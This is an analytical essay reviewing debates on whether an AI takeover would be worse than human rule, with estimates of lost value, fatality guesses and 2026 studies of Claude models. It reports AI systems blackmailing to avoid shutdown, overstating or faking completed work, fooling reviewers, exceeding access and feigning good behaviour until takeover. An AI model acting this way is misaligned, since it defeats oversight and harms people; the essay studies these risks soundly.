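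The factor of 100 could also separate two human altruists, so it favours human rule only if humans converge more than AIs do. Greenblatt bases his claim that they do on broad intuitions and what he calls vague historical analysis. Barnett doesn't expect most ways of reflecting to lead to the same conclusions. He asked why someone who trusts future humans' reflection shouldn't also trust AIs that would reach the same conclusions as those humans. Greenblatt said he would be happy with those AIs, so they disagree about how many AIs would reach those conclusions.

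Barnett's other reply was that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind. An AI that gives itself an extremely intense positive experience adds as much well-being as one that builds a second AI to enjoy the same experience. Greenblatt answered that selfish rulers would create far fewer minds, and that ten billion people, however happy, would be a very inefficient use of the galaxies. He also thought that current training would probably make AIs care about outcomes in the world rather than their own experiences. Barnett said that the small human population supported his case, because aligned AI might make a few billion people extremely rich, while unaligned AIs might form a much larger population, each with less wealth. Greenblatt thought that the value in either case would be negligible compared with the value that altruists created on purpose.

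Suppose, for illustration, that altruists use 1% of the resources and create 1,000 times as much well-being per unit as everyone else. They then produce about 91% of all well-being. If selfish enjoyment is equally efficient, they produce 1%. Barnett is right that motive makes no difference to the value of an experience, but his argument also requires AIs to spend whole galaxies on their own enjoyment, and he gives little evidence that they would.

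### Shah's toy model

Shah thought it "pretty wild" to expect unknown AI values to serve total utilitarianism better than human values would, when we know that some humans are total utilitarians. In the comments on Barnett's post, he illustrated this with a model in which there are a million possible sets of values that use humanity's high-level moral concepts, including his own. Humans and unaligned AIs each hold a random selection of these and weight them equally, but we already know that the human selection includes Shah's values.

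If humans hold 1,000 of the million possible sets of values, an aligned AI gives Shah's values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI with *S* sets of values has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of including Shah's, and gives them a weight of 1/*S* if it does. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, whatever the value of *S*. By Shah's standards, a takeover would destroy 99.9% of the expected value. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism or any other view that some humans are known to hold.

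The 99.9% figure assumes that humans hold only 1,000 of the million sets of values. If they held half a million, a takeover would destroy only half the value. The model also assumes that the AI's values are selected independently of ours, which Barnett denies because AIs are trained on human data. If there is a 10% chance that the AI takes its values from the human selection and a 90% chance that it draws them at random from the million, the expected weight on Shah's values is about 1/10,000, and the AI-run future keeps about 10% of the human-run future's value. With a 50% chance, it keeps about 50%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how likely training is to give the AI our values. Learning our concepts is not enough, because all million sets already use them.

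Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about the next generation of humans. He argued that we don't know what they will value, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a school of thought 500 years ago, so ordinary cultural change might eliminate it too. Shah partly agreed. He would think it pretty bad if a future generation gloried in war and slavery and could impose its values on the reachable universe. But he expects future humans' values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them. This doesn't require values to be genetic, since many human cultures might arrive at similar values for reasons that don't apply to AIs. He added that advanced AI may let people choose their future values more deliberately than they do now.

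Barnett pressed Shah about genetically engineered humans, humans uploaded to computers, and conscious aliens who arrive through a portal. Shah was broadly comfortable with the first two because he still expected their values to be close to his. The aliens worried him more than a human-level unaligned AI would, but less than unaligned AI in general, because they weren't superintelligent. His concern therefore depends on how similar to his own he expects a newcomer's values to be and how powerful the newcomer is, rather than on a general fear of change.

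Barnett could still be right if utilitarianism is a simple idea that many kinds of minds would discover. He compared it to the pyramid, a simple shape that other civilisations might well build too. Shah replied that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which an AI may lack. Barnett also suggested that AIs might drop some of our anti-utilitarian intuitions, such as our attachment to untouched nature. Shah pointed out that they might just as easily drop the utilitarian ones. An AI that drops both is still not a utilitarian, so the comparison favours humans unless there is a reason to think AIs would keep the utilitarian intuitions and drop the others.

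By the end, Barnett and Shah were closer than their tone suggested. Barnett put the chance that alignment work is harmful on total utilitarian grounds at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%. Shah agreed that it was plausibly harmful, but thought the reasons to expect AIs to be less utilitarian than humans were much stronger than all of Barnett's arguments combined. Even with a 40% chance of harm, alignment work could have a large expected benefit if the potential gains were large enough relative to the losses.

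### Delay and the charge of speciesism

Barnett also considers two views that give humans special treatment, both of which make alignment clearly valuable. The first, human species preservationism, values the survival of the species for its own sake. It also clearly supports delaying AI if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist. The second gives priority to people who are alive now or will be soon. Delay could deprive these people of great wealth and much longer lives, and Barnett thinks it would probably do them more harm than good if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three.

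That threshold matches a result from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which people keep gaining substantially from extra consumption as they get richer. If those gains shrink faster, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much lower, unless AI also reduces death rates.

In a later post, Barnett argued that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI is implicitly speciesist. He said it is persuasive because it likens AI takeover to disasters, such as an asteroid strike, that might leave no civilisation at all, whereas he compared takeover to one human generation replacing the next. He accepted that a utilitarian case for delay was possible, for instance if AIs would lack consciousness or care less about well-being than humans do, but he had found few people who argued for these claims in detail. One commenter objected that Barnett was shifting the burden of proof, because the claim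 that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one is also a strong one. Barnett replied that the evidence was too thin to favour either side, so the best response was to suspend judgement.

It is difficult for a longtermist deciding whether to delay AI to suspend judgement, because even a very small difference in value between human and AI rule could determine the answer. Greenblatt estimates that building AI a year earlier would increase the resources we can eventually reach by one part in ten billion. If a year's delay cut the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worthwhile in the long run if takeover destroyed more than one ten-millionth of the future's value.

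The charge of speciesism doesn't fit some of Barnett's main opponents. In a 2023 exchange with him, Greenblatt said handing the universe to aliens would keep 50–90% of the value of human control, and that he would also be fairly happy with dogs in control if they were made as intelligent as people. Soares looks forward to befriending aliens, even ant-like ones who would gladly lay eggs in our corpses, yet he expects misaligned AI to produce drastically worse outcomes than a random alien species would.

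Barnett suspected that they had swapped a bias towards humans for a bias towards evolved creatures. He found it bizarre to expect AIs trained on human writing to be more alien than actual aliens. Greenblatt replied that reading human text is only part of the training. He described an AI that learns from a huge quantity of low-quality text and is then aggressively selected for results, which rewards it for tricking its overseers. Barnett noted that evolution and human society reward deception too. The two disagree about what training does to an AI's motives, and someone with no attachment to any species could take either side.

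### Estimates of the loss

In the same 2023 exchange, Greenblatt wrote that AIs that took over would do worse things with the cosmic endowment, "e.g. 10-30% of the value". He later confirmed that this was the share such AIs might capture, and called it a lot. On this estimate, a takeover would destroy 70–90% of the value humans would have achieved.

A year later, under Barnett's post, he used a different baseline, the future he would favour after long reflection. He guessed that other humans would produce between a twentieth and a fifth as much value as that future, and unaligned AIs between a hundredth and a twentieth.

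| Estimate | Future | Value kept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AIs that take over | 10–30% | Human control |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Aliens | 50–90% | Human control |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Other humans in control | 5–20% | The future he would favour after reflection |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Unaligned AIs | 1–5% | The future he would favour after reflection |
| Barnett, 2023 | Unaligned AIs built immediately | 15% | Aligned AIs built immediately |
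| Barnett, 2023 | Unaligned AIs built in 100 years | 25% | Aligned AIs built immediately |
| Barnett, 2023 | Aligned AIs built in 100 years | 50% | Aligned AIs built immediately |

Greenblatt's two sets of figures agree fairly well. If we pair the optimistic ends of his 2024 ranges, and then the pessimistic ends, the AI-run future is worth 20–25% as much as the human-run one. The loss is only 4–15 percentage points when measured against the future he would favour, because he expects other humans to miss most of that value too.

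Barnett's 15% reflects how much he values people alive today, their relationships and their present values, so it doesn't show that he agrees. Much of this will be gone in a century, which is also why he thinks aligned AI would be worth only half as much if it arrived in 100 years. Both figures are compatible with his claim that a total utilitarian should be roughly indifferent between aligned and unaligned AIs.

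Soares sorted futures into seven categories, from strong utopia, which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, to strong dystopia. His odds, which he described as rough and unstable, imply that a humanity that never builds superintelligence and never falls to aliens has about a 14% chance of strong utopia and a 68% chance of weak utopia. Weak utopia is still at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations. By contrast, he expects misaligned AI to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland" by default, and thinks it implausible that its values would overlap much with ours.

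In 2018, Christiano guessed that we could recover 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI if the AIs flourished on their own terms. He said that more thought might move the figure down to zero or above 90%. Greenblatt said in 2023 that he had spent about one working day thinking about how much worse AI takeover would be than human control. He guessed that the people he would want to defer to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on the question.

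## Does it matter which AI takes over, and would a human dictator be worse?

An AI that seizes power is unlikely to be a typical AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of advanced AIs have good values, and that 1% of those seize power, compared with 20% of the AIs with bad values. Out of 1,000 AIs, 9 of the 900 with good values take over, and so do 20 of the 100 with bad values. AIs with good values therefore carry out only 9 of the 29 takeovers, or about 31%. If the rates are 2% and 4% instead, they carry out 18 of the 22 takeovers, or about 82%.

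The two cases differ so much because a bad AI is 20 times as likely as a good one to seize power in the first case, but only twice as likely in the second. If good AIs would create as much value as humans and bad ones none, a takeover would destroy 69% of the human-run future's expected value in the first case and 18% in the second. Even if Barnett is right that most unaligned AIs will resemble docile employees, we would still need to know which ones would stop being docile, and why.

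### Davidson's comparison

Humans who seize power are not typical either. Tom Davidson took both kinds of selection into account in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025), which compares an AI takeover with one by a person or small group using AI. MacAskill's comparison is broader, between AI-run and human-run futures in general. The two dangers are linked, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly won't seize power for itself but might help its owner do so.

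Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it. People still profit from selfishness, because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor AIs much more closely, and they use a lot of training to reward honesty and kindness. Davidson accepts that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AIs for tricking them, but he points out that developers are at least trying to reward only good behaviour, whereas evolution had no such goal.

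He then considers how a takeover should change our view of whoever carried it out. We know roughly how much human values vary, and most people like happiness, love and friendship. We know much less about what future AIs will want, so their values could more easily turn out to be terrible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moral quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for humans, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30 for AIs. If only those scoring below 40 seize power, the humans who do so will average about 35 and the AIs about 22, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

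Davidson thinks this picture is not quite right, because bad long-term goals aren't the main reason an AI would seize power. Anyone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to take over, even if the outcomes they want are good. The main restraint is a willingness to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make an AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. The two failures would probably occur together to some extent. But if obedience is especially hard to instil, good values might do less to stop an AI from seizing power, as in the case where bad AIs seize power only twice as often as good ones and 82% of takeovers are by good AIs.

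The process of seizing power might favor bad traits more strongly among humans than among AIs. Davidson expects humans who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. They may also be sadistic or want revenge, which seems less likely for an AI. But many cruel people hurt others to get what they want, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Davidson also thinks it matters a great deal that an AI able to take over would be extremely competent, and so less likely than a human to make disastrous mistakes, for instance in handling threats. A dictator who followed AI advice could do equally well, though.

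Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that future AIs may get much less of their training from people who want them to be kind. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train AIs mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a program checks the result. Such training could give AIs a drive to make progress minute by minute, or to avoid anything not strictly necessary for the task. An AI with these drives might waste large parts of the future, though Davidson still expects it to create a lot of value if its training also included some kindness. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

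### The replies on LessWrong

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, drew the opposite conclusion from Davidson's essay, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One commented that his own arguments suggested a human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. The essay's best support for this is its point that human values vary less than the values an AI might have. Even a ruthless dictator probably enjoys friendship and happiness, whereas an AI whose training went wrong might have almost any goal.

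Another reader thought that dictators might do terrible things to the people around them but would rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well. Someone else replied that a determined power-seeker would send out self-replicating probes to turn all reachable matter into energy stores for their own survival. What happens to distant galaxies matters more to longtermists than how the dictator behaves at home, because almost all of the cosmic endowment is far away.

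Several readers also thought that the world could recover more easily from a human takeover, because people die and can change their minds. But a dictator could ask a superintelligence how to stay in power, and its advice might include a way to live forever.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, replied that Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. He thought it would be easy enough if developers only trained models to imitate human text and added a little training on human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, and he thought this would make alignment much harder. The difficulty of alignment would then affect both how likely a takeover is and how bad the AI's values would be if one happened.

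A more basic objection is that good behaviour in training may reveal little about an AI's values. An AI that wants only paperclips, and knows that developers are training it, would behave as nicely as possible until it could take over. Training would reward it as much as an AI that is kind. Davidson suggests that "bootstrapping might work", which could mean using AIs that developers already trust to supervise slightly more capable ones. This would help only if the first AIs deserve that trust.

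### The evidence from 2026

Hubinger thinks highly of some existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub, he compared what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want. He called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about future systems. His view supports Davidson's claim about average AIs and humans, but it is little evidence about the AIs and humans that would seize power.

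Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how well training can improve an AI's character. They gave Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

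The researchers got the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the text by training the model to advise users who faced dilemmas of their own. This model also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

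These results support Davidson's view that developers can shape an AI's character through its training data, and that the effects can carry over to quite different situations. But the tests mostly measure whether an AI respects limits on its behaviour. An AI that takes over has already broken such limits, and we cannot infer from a blackmail test how it would use the resources of a galaxy. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that, as developers expand training that rewards results, standard training in good behaviour may not generalise as well as it used to.

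In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. This is a problem for Davidson's premise that developers can monitor what AIs are thinking. Lindsey's team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

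Greenblatt found signs of the drives Davidson feared. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he described using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often exaggerated what they had done, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. He blamed this mainly on training that rewards work for looking good when it is hard to check. He did not think the models had coherent misaligned goals, and gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much rarer on similar tasks within a year. But he expected similar problems to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

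Anthropic reached a related diagnosis after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems. Neither suggests sadism or a wish for revenge, which fits Davidson's expectation that AIs are less likely than humans to inflict cruelty for its own sake. But a ruler with that willingness to do harm could still waste nearly all of the future's value.

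All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still partly supervise. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, said that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

### Who survives, and who gets the galaxies

How an AI treats living people is weak evidence of how it would use the cosmic endowment. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that about half of the people alive at the time of a misaligned takeover would die in expectation. He put the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Before the Debate Week, he had guessed one in three for a shorter period.

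Greenblatt expects the AIs' industrial expansion to be the largest single cause of extinction. They might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. AIs that cared about people even slightly might accept this loss, or aliens who cared about humans might compensate them for it. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least some such reason to spare people, and about a 70% chance that it would be enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, or if several were competing and couldn't agree to slow down.

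Overall, he gives a 15% chance that the expansion would cause extinction. He adds a 4% chance that AIs would exterminate people because they wanted them dead or altered beyond recognition. If the expansion spares humanity, he thinks the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. AIs might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, and a weaker AI would have more reason to, because it could not be sure of winning otherwise.

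One commenter under Greenblatt's notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would have even a small reason to keep people alive. The commenter argued that an AI probably wouldn't have taken over if developers had managed to make it care about humans in the right way. This is the selection problem again, and its force depends on whether an AI can fail to be obedient but still care about people. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need only a little concern for people to keep them alive, which is easier to reconcile with failed alignment.

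Even if he is right, the survival of everyone on Earth would show only that the AIs were willing to give up a billionth of their resources. They could use the rest for something worthless.

### Takeovers worse than extinction

An AI that wants something unrelated to people, such as paperclips, has no obvious reason to create vast suffering for its own sake, though it might do so as a by-product. Greenblatt is more worried about an AI that has specific preferences about people because they featured so heavily in its training. Such an AI could make the future somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than if someone were trying to maximize suffering. An AI might also harm people, or threaten to, to extract something from others who care about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

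AIs with values close to ours could therefore produce some of the worst futures as well as some of the best. The same is true of human dictators, who understand happiness but may also want their enemies to suffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictator has a 95% chance of creating a future worth 8% of the best feasible one, and a 5% chance of creating one as bad as the best is good. The expected value is 2.6% (7.6% minus 5%), lower than that of an AI certain to create a future worth 3%, even though the dictator would usually do better. If suffering counted twice as much, the dictator's expected value would be −2.4%.

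Davidson thinks sadism and revenge make futures of this kind more likely under a human than under an AI, which is a strong reason for people who give suffering extra weight to fear human takeover. The evidence about AI character from 2026 is less useful here because it comes from ordinary failures, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI with total power would do something monstrous.

### Making a takeover less bad

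If the values of an AI that takes over matter this much, it may be worth trying to improve them in case attempts to prevent a takeover fail. Davidson proposes changing the automated tasks that developers use for training. An AI learning to write software could work in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, instead of alone. Developers would sometimes assess its honesty and how it treated people, as well as whether the program worked. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to take over and more likely to create a good future if it did.

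The experiments on Claude support parts of this proposal. Kutasov and colleagues found that training worked better on their dilemmas when they made some of the training environments more varied, even by adding tools the model did not need. Removing bad examples seems less promising. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that unwanted behaviour often survived after developers filtered examples of it out of the training data. In some cases, having a different model write the responses to a small set of prompts removed a tendency to blackmail, while dropping those prompts did not.

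Better data may not be enough if training rewards the wrong behavior. Greenblatt notes that training in good character has not stopped models from overselling their work, and that they sometimes fool other AIs assigned to review it. The assessments in Davidson's simulated company would have to be hard to fool, or the AI might learn only to seem kind.

In his work on backup plans for misaligned AI, Lukas Finnveden considers which traits we should want an AI to have if we fail to align it. Greenblatt's analysis suggests some candidates. A patient AI would lose less by delaying its expansion to spare people, and one that could make reliable agreements with other AIs would be less likely to kill people in an industrial race. An AI with no wish to hurt people would be less likely to create a future worse than an empty universe.

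These traits would improve the outcome of a takeover only if they survived in the AIs for which training in obedience fails. In the first invented example, suppose that training gave good values to half of the AIs that would otherwise have bad ones, without making them any less likely to seize power. There would still be 29 takeovers per 1,000 AIs, but the share carried out by AIs with good values would rise from 31% to 66%.

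Davidson points out that caring about human welfare can give an AI a reason to seek power. An obedient AI that was indifferent to how the future went would lack this reason. Developers who try to make a takeover less bad could therefore make one more likely, unless they also teach the AI to respect limits on how it pursues its goals.
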